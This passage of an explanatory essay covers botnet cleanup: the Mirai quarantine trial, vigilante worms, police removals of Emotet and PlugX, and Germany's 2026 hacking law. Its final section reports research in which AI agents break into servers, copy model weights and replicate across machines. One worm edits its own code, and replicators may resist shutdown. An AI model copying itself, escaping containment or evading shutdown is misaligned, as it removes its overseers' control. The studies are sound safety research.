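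The provider emailed one group of customers. It put another in quarantine, which blocked all but 41 websites and displayed instructions for removing Mirai. Customers could usually end the quarantine by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, even if those steps hadn't worked. The provider told the third group nothing for 14 days.

The team also had results from an earlier quarantine with less clear instructions, and from two groups of customers who received no messages about such infections. The team counted a customer's devices as clean after 14 days only if it detected no infection for another 21 days.

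| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median length of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Randomised trial** | | | |
| No message | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| **Other groups** | | | |
| Earlier quarantine | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| No message, cheaper brand | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| No message, business customers | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

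Email made no detectable difference. Quarantine worked better than sending no message (p = 0.036), but the groups were small. After two weeks, about 3 of the 40 quarantined customers still had an infection, compared with 11 of the 43 who received no message.

A restart removes Mirai, which helps explain the high rate among people who heard nothing. About 37% of the infections in that group disappeared from the monitoring data within an hour, perhaps because somebody switched the device off. Infections lasted longer among business customers, who had more routers and security cameras. These devices probably run without interruption.

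Çetin and colleagues also interviewed 76 customers and read the provider's correspondence. Only half of the interviewees in the email group remembered getting the message. Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run anti-virus software on a PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But disconnecting a device works even if the owner doesn't know what Mirai is, and around 40% of the quarantined group said they had done so, compared with 7.5% of the email group.

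Quarantine burdens the provider, though. About half of quarantined customers called the help desk, and some complained that they couldn't work. Few providers had such a system, and Çetin and colleagues doubted that many more would pay for one without pressure from governments. Providers had also lacked a strong reason to act on Conficker.

### Why so few customers caught it again

The team followed the 97 customers from the earlier quarantine for another five months. Only five of them (5%) had a new infection, although most of the laboratory devices had caught Mirai again within an hour.

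Some of these customers had probably left the device unplugged, changed its password, or reset their router in a way that made the device unreachable from outside. But most customers who had received no message also stayed clean for at least three weeks. Çetin and colleagues considered whether malware that their monitors couldn't recognise had infected the devices instead. They couldn't rule this out, but they found no sign of it and had no satisfactory explanation.

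This makes it less likely that constant reinfection fully explains Mirai's survival. When the trial began, the provider had about 150 infected customers on a typical day. Most infections lasted only days, so new ones must have kept appearing, but most of these seem to have been in other people's homes.

Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* used 7,500 honeypots and 300 million attempted infections to estimate how competing versions of Mirai spread. It found that Mirai and its variants would die out without "continuous pushes from bootstrapping", in which operators start new infections themselves instead of relying on infected devices to spread the malware.

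In the epidemic equation, this means the spread rate b is lower than the cleanup rate c, but operators also add s new infections every day. As long as most vulnerable devices are clean, the number of infected devices settles at about s/(c − b).

Suppose b is 0.4 a day, c is 0.5, and operators add 1,000 infections a day. The number of infected devices settles at 1,000/0.1 = 10,000. If the operators stop, it falls by roughly 10% a day, to 100 after about 46 days and below one after about three months. These rates are invented, but they show how a botnet can be large and still depend on its operators.

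If Griffioen's result holds generally, a single Mirai botnet should fade fairly quickly once its operator is gone, whereas Conficker went on infecting machines for years without orders from anyone. The Mirai family has lasted because its code is public, people still make money from it, and shops keep selling insecure devices.

### Hajime and BrickerBot

Some people tried to stop Mirai by breaking into the same devices first. In October 2016, researchers at the security company Rapidity Networks discovered Hajime, a worm that blocked some of the routes Mirai used to get in and contained no code for attacking anyone. Its unknown author left a message on infected devices that began, "Just a white hat [a hacker with good intentions], securing some systems." The security company Kaspersky estimated in April 2017 that Hajime had infected almost 300,000 devices.

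Nobody is known to have used Hajime for an attack. But its author could send new code to every infected device at any time, and the owners, who hadn't agreed to any of this, had only the message as assurance. The protection also lasted only until the device restarted, which erased Hajime just as it erased Mirai and left the device open to whichever program reached it first.

BrickerBot, which the security company Radware reported in April 2017, damaged insecure devices so badly that many never worked again. Its creator, who used the name Janit0r, told the news site Bleeping Computer that the botnet attacks of 2016 had prompted the project, and blamed manufacturers and others for leaving devices insecure. Janit0r called the project "Internet Chemotherapy" and, on retiring in December 2017, claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, though nobody has confirmed that number.

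Some of the harm is better documented. In April 2017, customers of Sierra Tel, a telephone company in rural California, lost their Internet connections when their modems failed, and the company needed nearly two weeks to restore service. Janit0r claimed a part in this outage and in disabling tens of thousands of modems in India that July.

A destroyed device can't be infected again, so BrickerBot may have slowed Mirai a little, much as patching would have. But the owners and their providers bore the cost, and a replacement could be just as insecure. The people running the ARPANET's computers, by contrast, had agreed to take part when Tomlinson's Reaper removed Creeper from them.

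### The largest device botnets by 2026

Criminals were still setting records with Mirai's code in 2025. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, measured an attack of 29.7 terabits per second from a botnet called Aisuru, nearly 48 times the size of the 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity. Cloudflare estimated that Aisuru had one to four million infected devices, a wide range because these botnets are still hard to count. A related botnet, Kimwolf, consisted mostly of cheap Android TV boxes. The Chinese research group XLab counted about 1.8 million of them in late 2025.

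In March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the servers behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets. American prosecutors said the four had infected more than three million devices. The takedown left the devices open to infection by another operator.

BADBOX 2.0, a successor to the botnet of pre-infected Android devices, was larger still. Google sued its operators in July 2025 and said it had infected more than ten million devices. Unlike Mirai, its malware survives a restart.

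In September 2024, American authorities acted against a botnet of about 260,000 devices that used a customised version of Mirai. They attributed it to a Chinese company with links to the government. With a court's permission, the FBI took over the command servers and also sent the infected devices an order that disabled the malware. The owners didn't have to do anything, but the order didn't fix the flaws that had let the malware in.

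## Emotet and PlugX: removal by orders sent to infected machines

By the time the FBI disabled that botnet, police had used the same approach against Emotet, a criminal botnet, and were using it against PlugX, a spying program whose operators had abandoned many of its copies. In both cases, police took over the channel that carried orders to infected machines and used it to send a command that switched the program off. The Xerox worm had a similar stop command, but the users of the computers it ran on had agreed to the experiment, whereas most people with Emotet or PlugX on their computers didn't know it was there.

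### What Emotet's operators sold

Emotet first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. Its operators later turned to breaking into computers and selling the access. As Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) explains, other criminals paid to have their own programs installed on computers that already had Emotet. Some of these programs stole banking details, and others were ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

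An infection usually began with an email with a Word document attached, such as an invoice or information about COVID-19. If the recipient opened the document and allowed the code inside to run, Emotet installed itself and could then spread to other computers on the same network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes a 2017 infection at a North Carolina school district that disabled its network for about two weeks and cost it more than $1.4 million.

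Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that the group behind Emotet moved $10.5 million through one virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. The $10.5 million may not all have been profit, but these figures suggest that the group could easily have afforded to replace some seized servers.

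### The seizure of January 2021

According to *Gefangen im Netz*, a talk by a Frankfurt prosecutor (Bertram, 2022), the German investigation started when the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, received the address of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware for Emotet. The server's logs had carelessly been left open for anyone to read, and they led to a server in Germany. That server was a dead end, but the BKA's analysis of Emotet itself produced better leads, and investigators went on to monitor many more servers.

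Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world and kept changing them. Emotet also found its servers by numerical address instead of by domain name, so the police couldn't take over a list of names, as defenders had with Conficker and GameOver Zeus. They had to take control of the servers, which authorities from eight countries did in a joint operation on 26 January 2021. Ukrainian police searched a suspect's home and questioned him and two witnesses.

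Police outside the United States then replaced the copies of Emotet on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded it during their next routine update. The file cut the computers off from Emotet's operators and made them contact a police server instead.

It is unclear how many computers this involved. The FBI's sworn statement put the number infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021 at about 1.6 million, based on Internet addresses. Bertram says that more than 50,000 systems were redirected to the police server. The FBI's figure is a total for the whole period, so it includes computers that had since been cleaned, and probably some that appeared under several addresses. But WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) put the number still infected in April 2021 at roughly a million, which is hard to reconcile with Bertram's figure.

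### Why the removal waited until April

The police file was set to remove Emotet on 25 April. Until then, Emotet stayed on the computers but couldn't reach its operators. When SearchSecurity asked about the delay for its article *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the BKA pointed to its January statement, which said the agency wanted to identify the infected systems, both to secure evidence and so that their owners could clean them completely.

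The delay helped owners because Emotet's main purpose was to install other programs, which the police file didn't remove. If Emotet had disappeared in January, an owner might never have looked for the ransomware or password stealer it had installed. The authorities passed the addresses to national computer emergency teams, which could ask Internet providers to warn their customers. Judging by the Conficker figures, many customers probably did nothing.

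On 25 April the police file stopped Emotet and removed the settings that made it start whenever the computer restarted. Emotet's program file stayed on the disk but no longer ran.

### The return in November

Emotet's operators returned less than seven months later. In mid-November 2021, the security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that computers infected with Trickbot, another criminal botnet, were installing a new version of Emotet. In The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), Cryptolaemus, a group of volunteers who had helped the police track Emotet, said that the two botnets had worked together like this before and that the group had known it could happen again. The new botnet was small at first, but ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) soon reported that its number of servers was growing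 rapidly. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that the operators were sending less spam than at Emotet's peak, but the group expected the volume to rise.

The removal had deleted almost everything the operators had on other people's computers. They still had, or could get, the software for making new copies, and they could rent new servers. A security researcher quoted by HKCERT also concluded that the takedown hadn't stopped them from rebuilding. They needed only a way onto a first batch of computers, and Trickbot supplied it. Emotet had installed Trickbot on many computers in earlier years, and the April removal didn't delete it. Some of the machines that helped Emotet return may therefore have been ones that Emotet had originally infected.

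In the equation used for Mirai, deleting every copy brings the number of infected machines to zero but doesn't reduce s, the infections that operators add, if the operators are free to start again. Emotet's customers lost their supplier for almost ten months, and its operators had to rebuild from a small base, so the removal interrupted the business but didn't end it. The police seem to have drawn a similar lesson, and in May 2024 they went after several such suppliers at once. heise's *Operation Endgame* reports that they seized more than 100 servers and disabled 1,300 domain names belonging to the groups behind Trickbot and five other programs.

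### A spying program that its operators left behind

PlugX gives an intruder remote control of a Windows computer. Groups linked to Chinese intelligence have used it for more than 15 years, according to *Unplugging PlugX*, a talk by two researchers at the French security company Sekoia (Aimé and Meslay, 2024). The U.S. Department of Justice says in *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* that the Chinese government paid a group known as Mustang Panda to develop the version discussed here. The group's targets included governments and businesses in Europe and Asia, as well as Chinese dissidents.

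One variant copies itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer. Aimé and Meslay think it was meant to get into air-gapped networks, which have no Internet connection, and carry files out of them. But people lend USB drives and travel with them, so the worm spread far beyond any plausible list of targets. The security company Sophos found outbreaks in Papua New Guinea and Ghana in January 2023, and later in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

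Every copy of the PlugX worm that Sophos examined contacted the same IP address. By September 2023 the operators no longer held that address, and Sekoia paid $7 to take it over. Its researchers expected a few thousand computers to make contact, as was usual with such addresses, but they told The Record that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted their server every day. Over six months, more than 2.5 million different addresses did so.

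As with Conficker, changing addresses inflate the longer total, so the daily figure is probably a better guide to the number of infected computers. If 95,000 computers each got a new address once a week (an invented rate), they would produce about 2.5 million addresses in 26 weeks with no new infections, so the two figures needn't conflict. The phrase "several million victims worldwide", in a French press release reproduced in Senki's *PlugX Infections*, may come from counting each address as a victim.

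The infected computers were still vulnerable after the operators lost interest. Unlike with Conficker, anyone who held the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send the computers any command. A criminal could have bought the address for $7, but Sekoia's purchase prevented that for as long as the company kept it.

### The French-led removal

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could have sent it to every infected computer that contacted the server, but those computers belonged to strangers in many countries. Sekoia told the authorities that remote removal was possible and offered them its data. The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation, and by July 2024 French police had control of the server, according to Courthouse News.

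Sekoia spent a week building a website where officials from other countries could see the infections in their own country and choose which networks to clean. When an infected computer on a chosen network next contacted the server, the server sent it a small program that removed PlugX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the data, 22 were interested in removal and ten went ahead.

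The server sent the removal program 59,475 times to 5,539 addresses, an average of almost 11 times per address. Some addresses probably had many infected computers behind them. Some computers may also have contacted the server again because the removal failed or somebody plugged in an infected drive. The number of computers cleaned could therefore be well above or below 5,539.

### The American warrants

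The FBI tested the deletion command before using it and found that it worked, didn't interfere with infected computers' legitimate functions and didn't collect any of the owners' files. In August 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania issued the first of nine warrants authorising the FBI to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, and the government announced the operation later that month.

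The FBI deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Vumetric's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Much of the gap could be due to computers that changed addresses and were counted more than once, and some owners had presumably cleaned or replaced their computers before the first warrant. These two numbers don't show what share of the infected computers the FBI cleaned.

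The FBI asked Internet providers to notify the owners. They received the notice after the deletion, so they had no chance to refuse.

### Infections an order can't reach

A deletion order only works on a machine that contacts the server while somebody has permission to send the order. This variant of PlugX seems to have been made for air-gapped networks, where computers never contact the server. Those computers don't receive the order or appear in Sekoia's figures, and the same is true of a laptop that stays switched off until the last warrant has expired.

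Aimé and Meslay also knew of four command servers for the USB variant, and Sekoia had bought the address of one. Copies that contacted a different server wouldn't have received Sekoia's order. Some programs can't be removed this way because they have no deletion command and accept updates only from their operators.

USB drives make removal harder, because an infected drive in a desk drawer can't receive an order and may reinfect a computer that the police have cleaned. A single order also lowers the number of infections without changing how fast the worm spreads or how fast people clean their machines. In the epidemic model's first example, with b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, 800 of 1,000 machines were infected. If an order cleaned 95% of them, 40 would be left, but at the same rates the number would climb back to about 590 after ten days and 795 after twenty. An old USB worm spreads far more slowly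 than that. It may already be below the threshold, and then the order would just speed up its decline. Sekoia's published totals aren't enough to tell whether it is.

### The argument over permission

The case for removal is largely that owners do little about infections themselves. Conficker infections took well over a year to halve, even though internet providers could get lists of infected customers. An infected computer also puts other people at risk, because it can infect their machines and whoever gains control of it can use it against them. With PlugX, leaving the computers alone would have meant trusting that nobody hostile would ever get hold of the address.

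However, the police are running a program on a computer whose owner is usually not suspected of anything and hasn't agreed to it. Even careful testing can't cover every computer. Carhart and Hoff's warning that a hasty cleanup can interrupt an industrial process applies here too, and the police are less likely than the owner to know that a particular machine controls one. An owner may also want to keep the malware as evidence of what an intruder took.

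The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a channel the police can use to send a deletion order can usually carry other orders too, including one to copy the owner's files. Nothing technical limits the police to deletion, so the law has to set the limits and somebody has to check that the police obeyed them.

American prosecutors responded by seeking a judge's approval first and keeping their request narrow. In the Emotet case, they stressed that the police file affected only what the criminals had installed, and that foreign officers, not the FBI, had put it on the servers. Analysts at the security company Malwarebytes thought this wording showed how legally awkward it is to send code through a botnet. The FBI has since become more willing to intervene directly. In April 2021, with Emotet's removal still pending, it deleted hundreds of back doors from Microsoft Exchange mail servers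 without the owners' consent. It later removed the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and in January 2024 it acted against hundreds of home and office routers that Russian military intelligence was using.

Judges approved these operations without hearing from the owners of the thousands of infected computers, because the government normally applies for a warrant without the other side present. Their approval is therefore limited evidence that the operations were lawful. A judge found the PlugX request lawful nine times, but that doesn't show how a court would rule if an owner whose computer had been damaged sued.

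German prosecutors had a harder time finding a legal basis. Bertram describes a "hybrid" order that combined seizure with the use of technical means and covered servers discovered later. For other steps, the prosecutors relied on the doctrine that a legal power includes whatever is necessary to use it. Critics welcomed the end of Emotet but argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and wanted a legal review.

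### Computers in other countries

Police powers normally stop at national borders, but botnets spread across them. For Emotet, the Germans sent formal requests for help to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania. They drafted the requests with their colleagues there because each country could do only what its own law allowed. The Netherlands had recently passed a law that let its police hack. But the file then went to infected computers all over the world, probably including many in countries that had no part in the operation.

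The PlugX campaign respected borders more, since each government decided whether to clean the computers on its own territory, but as a result it almost certainly missed most of the botnet. The 5,539 addresses in the international campaign and the 4,258 American computers and networks add up to fewer than 10,000, compared with at least 90,000 addresses a day in Sekoia's earlier count. These figures use different units and may overlap, so the comparison is rough.

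### Germany's new law

In 2026 the German government proposed giving its police the explicit power they had lacked in 2021. Its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), would allow the BKA and the Federal Police to redirect dangerous traffic and to read, delete or change data connected with an attack, without the knowledge of the people affected. It would apply to any system that poses such a danger, so presumably to an innocent owner's infected computer as well as an attacker's server.

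The bill has several safeguards, which it details for the Federal Police. Officers must limit their changes to data connected with the attack as far as technically possible, and undo them afterwards if they can. If they enter a private system without consent in a way that lets them collect data, there must be an urgent danger to something important, such as somebody's life or the computers of a large number of people. They also need a court order. In an emergency senior officers can give the order themselves, but it lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. A system counts as private if it is for personal use and could reveal a lot about somebody's life, so a home PC would usually be protected and a company's server wouldn't.

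The Bundestag passed the law on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, according to Newtalk's *德國國會通過強化網路安全法 擴大政府防禦網攻權限* (2026). The AfD, the Greens and the Left voted against it. The Left objected that police could secretly enter people's systems and read, alter or delete what they found. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, accepted that the state needed to be able to do more, but warned of new security risks and heavy burdens for companies not involved in an attack. Herpig, a researcher, wanted the government to spell out the risks, including accidental damage and the spread of its hacking tools, before extending the powers.

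The interior ministry answered that prevention alone is no longer enough. It argued that AI has made weaknesses faster to find and easier to attack (Schebitz, 2026, *Aktive Cyberabwehr*). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, approved the law later in November.

A day after its vote on the police law, the Bundestag passed a law for the intelligence agencies. Martin (2026) reports in *German parliament passes law giving spy agencies hacking, sabotage powers* that the new law lets the agencies hack systems in other countries and take down servers run by hostile state-backed hackers. Other governments may not accept a German law as permission to do that on their territory.

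## AI systems that copy themselves: the experiments of 2024 to 2026

Like earlier worms, Emotet and PlugX could do only what they were programmed to do. When a computer's owner closed every route Conficker was programmed to use, it couldn't find another. Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether an AI model can find its own way to copy itself to other machines.

### What an AI model needs in order to spread

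A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers also known as parameters. To do anything on another machine, it also needs two kinds of software: a program that runs the weights, and a harness, which carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. A model with a harness is often called an agent. A full copy contains the weights, both kinds of software, and the prompt that gives the model its instructions.

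Copying a language model is slow because its weights are so large. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a 122-billion-parameter model that takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit connection would take more than two and a half hours, whereas most worms are small enough to send in a second or so. The copy also needs suitable hardware. This model ran on two data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent.

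But an AI model can adapt to machines that nobody prepared it for. In the epidemic equation, large weights lower the spread rate b, and the need for special hardware lowers N, the number of machines the program could infect. Adaptability could raise both, because patching one flaw no longer protects a machine that has others.

### Copying without breaking in

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first of these experiments in December 2024. The team used two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and told each to replicate itself on a computer it already had access to. An attempt succeeded if it produced a separate, running copy with the same functions. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in 90%. In further tests in 2025, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 70% of trials.

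The work was mostly routine system administration, such as copying files, starting programs and checking for errors. The Fudan experiments showed that a model could install itself on a suitable machine it had been given, but they didn't test whether it could obtain one.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted early warning of replication because it might be hard to reverse. AISI thought the consequences could range from a nuisance, like an unusually persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Its RepliBench, published in 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues, covers more of what replication requires. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, include obtaining resources such as money and computers, getting a model's weights out of its developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping the copy running for a long time.

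RepliBench tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many components of it and were improving quickly. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds at a task only 7% of the time would score 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The tasks were separate, so nobody knew whether one model could complete them all in sequence.

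### Palisade's tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested breaking in and copying together. They gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there. Each target server ran a web application that the team had written with one easily exploited flaw and no further defences. They ran the experiment more than 1,000 times, varying the model, the wording of the prompt and the type of flaw.

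Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so an agent that uses them has no access to their weights. In runs with these models, the agent copied the weights of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead. The table gives the results for the first target, with the oldest and newest versions tested from each closed family.

| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
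|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
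| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The highest figure, 81%, is therefore for a model installing a different model, and it measures skill at hacking and installation. The best result for a model copying itself is 33%. Leaving out refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, particularly since refusals varied with the wording and people can train them out of an open-weight model. Perhaps the most important comparison is between generations. The rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026.

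The team also tested whether a copy could make another copy. With the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% when that copy attacked a second target and 6% for a third. If each stage allowed only one attempt, all three would succeed about once in a thousand tries, but a copy could try again. At 6%, it would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, and a population grows only if the average copy produces more than one successor before somebody removes it. Whether such a program would spread therefore depends heavily on how many targets it could find and how long it could keep running.

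In the most striking run, the team started the 27-billion-parameter model on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help, and each copy launched the next attack. The team then ended the experiment. They had rented all four machines and arranged for each copy to have the location of its next target.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that this was much easier than a real attack. Real applications rarely store login details where these ones did, and companies have monitoring and other defences. Outside a laboratory, the model would also have to find its own targets, as the Morris worm did. They think the biggest obstacle would probably be finding servers that are reachable, have a flaw the model can exploit and have suitable GPUs.

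Watkins, an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Watkins didn't consider it feasible for something as powerful as Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models, to replicate itself, and was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up what they already do. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers leave traces, but point out that companies working with AI move large models all the time. They also note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while a typical company takes ten days to detect an intrusion.

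### A worm on a simulated company network

A team led from the University of Toronto used a smaller model and a more varied set of targets. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that chose how to attack each machine. The team released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine, of a kind common in real networks. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU.

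An infected machine with a GPU could run the model. Copies on weaker machines sent prompts to that machine over the network, so the worm could also use devices that couldn't hold the weights. This partly solved the hardware problem, though the worm still needed a GPU somewhere.

The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the 33-machine network. The paper also gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. 23.1 is 73.8% of 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm found. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first.

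The agent identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, usually because of mistakes in the attack code it wrote. The worm spread anyway because the surviving copies kept trying. Guan and colleagues add that these copies could reinfect a machine after somebody had cleaned it, the same problem that defeated the staff of the MIT Statistics Center in 1988.

Patching might also offer less protection than it did against earlier worms. The team added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the agent access to published information about those flaws. The agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Conficker was still finding unpatched computers years after Microsoft's patch, so a worm that could use new flaws within days would have many targets.

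The main experiment skipped an important step, setting up the model on a captured machine. The team had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs. Guan and colleagues say sharing GPUs didn't inflate how far the worm spread, but may have made it spread faster. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). The agent kept making errors when it tried to install itself unaided, so the team had also written tools to help it. With the tools, 88% of installations on captured machines worked. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, judged the worm "pretty successful" at every stage.

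Several times, the agent changed its own code after a failed attempt, so the team made it a rule to enforce containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent couldn't interfere with it. One safeguard blocked outgoing traffic, and another was meant to stop the worm running outside the test network. Ray had followed a similar principle with Tierra, whose containment didn't depend on predicting what the organisms would become. The researchers also checked each machine directly instead of trusting the worm's logs.

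### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Palisade's and Toronto's copies needed at least one data-centre GPU. But on 12 October 2026, two Anthropic researchers wrote that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across Internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*).

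The first part of the experiment tested whether a small model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters set up working inference (running a trained model to produce output) on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Ordinary malware, by contrast, generally runs only on the kinds of device its author prepared it for.

They then tested whether cheap devices could run a useful model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that they split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $55. No single box could hold the model. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that rate,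 a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens takes 17 minutes. If making one copy took 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), the boxes would need about a day and a half.

The third experiment tested the whole cycle. The researchers built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started a worm on one of them. They told it to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

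Small models did better when each generation of copies left notes for the next. Their success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In 2011, Iliopoulos and colleagues had found no malware that gained abilities without a programmer. The notes are a modest example of copies passing on something useful that no programmer had written, although they helped with only one part of the cycle.

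### The forecast

Zhou and Freeman based their warning on how quickly small open-weight models had improved, which they measured. They estimated that, at the same rate, one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They called this a rough estimate and wrote that small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. It should soon be easy to check whether a small model can complete the same test.

Even if a small model can match GLM-5.2, it may not fit on a TV box, because "small" here means up to about 30 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a common degree of compression, a model that size needs about 15 gigabytes, nearly four times the memory of one box. A 9-billion-parameter model would need 4.5 gigabytes, which is still too much. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would therefore be capable enough, but it would still have to run across slow, scattered hardware. The experiment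 with 15 boxes showed that this problem can be overcome but is severe.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, the replicator would need about 48 days to grow from one device to the 64,500 that Mirai infected in its first 20 hours. That would give defenders more time, if somebody noticed the replicator early.

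Slow growth also makes a program easier to push below the epidemic threshold. A program that doubles every three days grows by about 0.23 per device per day (ln 2 / 3). In the Dutch-led Mirai trial, half of the infections among customers who received no message were gone within 66 hours, a cleanup rate of about 0.25 per day. If a replicator's spread rate b were 0.23 and its infections disappeared as quickly as Mirai's, it would die out without any organised effort. The comparison is rough because Mirai disappeared whenever somebody restarted the device, which may not be true of another program, and because a doubling time measured in the real world would already include removals.

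### Would it be hard to shut down?

Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders would struggle to stop a replicator of this kind, since no single machine would control the rest. A developer can stop a model that runs in its own data centre, but nobody controls where people run an open-weight model. If the program also took no orders from an operator, it would lack the kind of command channel that police took over with Emotet and PlugX.

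The argument is sound but incomplete, because a program with no central control can still disappear quickly. The Morris worm had none and was mostly gone in two days, while Conficker kept spreading for years after its operators had lost control of most of it. The difference was largely due to who owned the infected machines and whether those owners patched them. Owners of cheap TV boxes are more like Conficker's victims than like the administrators who dealt with the Morris worm in 1988, which supports Anthropic's concern.

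The experiments don't demonstrate this resilience, though. The imitation Android devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so the model ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the worm. In the test with the real TV boxes, each box ran a different piece of the model, so unplugging one would presumably have stopped the worm too. No model that Zhou and Freeman tested was both capable enough to complete the cycle and small enough to run on one of the devices it was meant to spread to.

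### How others responded

The imitation devices also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that this makes their result an upper limit on what would happen with real devices. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the two researchers had removed some security steps.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the headline for this reason. He pointed out that the researchers had used their own software to launch the AI programs, explicitly prompted them to spread, and deliberately left the targets open. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology site The Register raised similar objections.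 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

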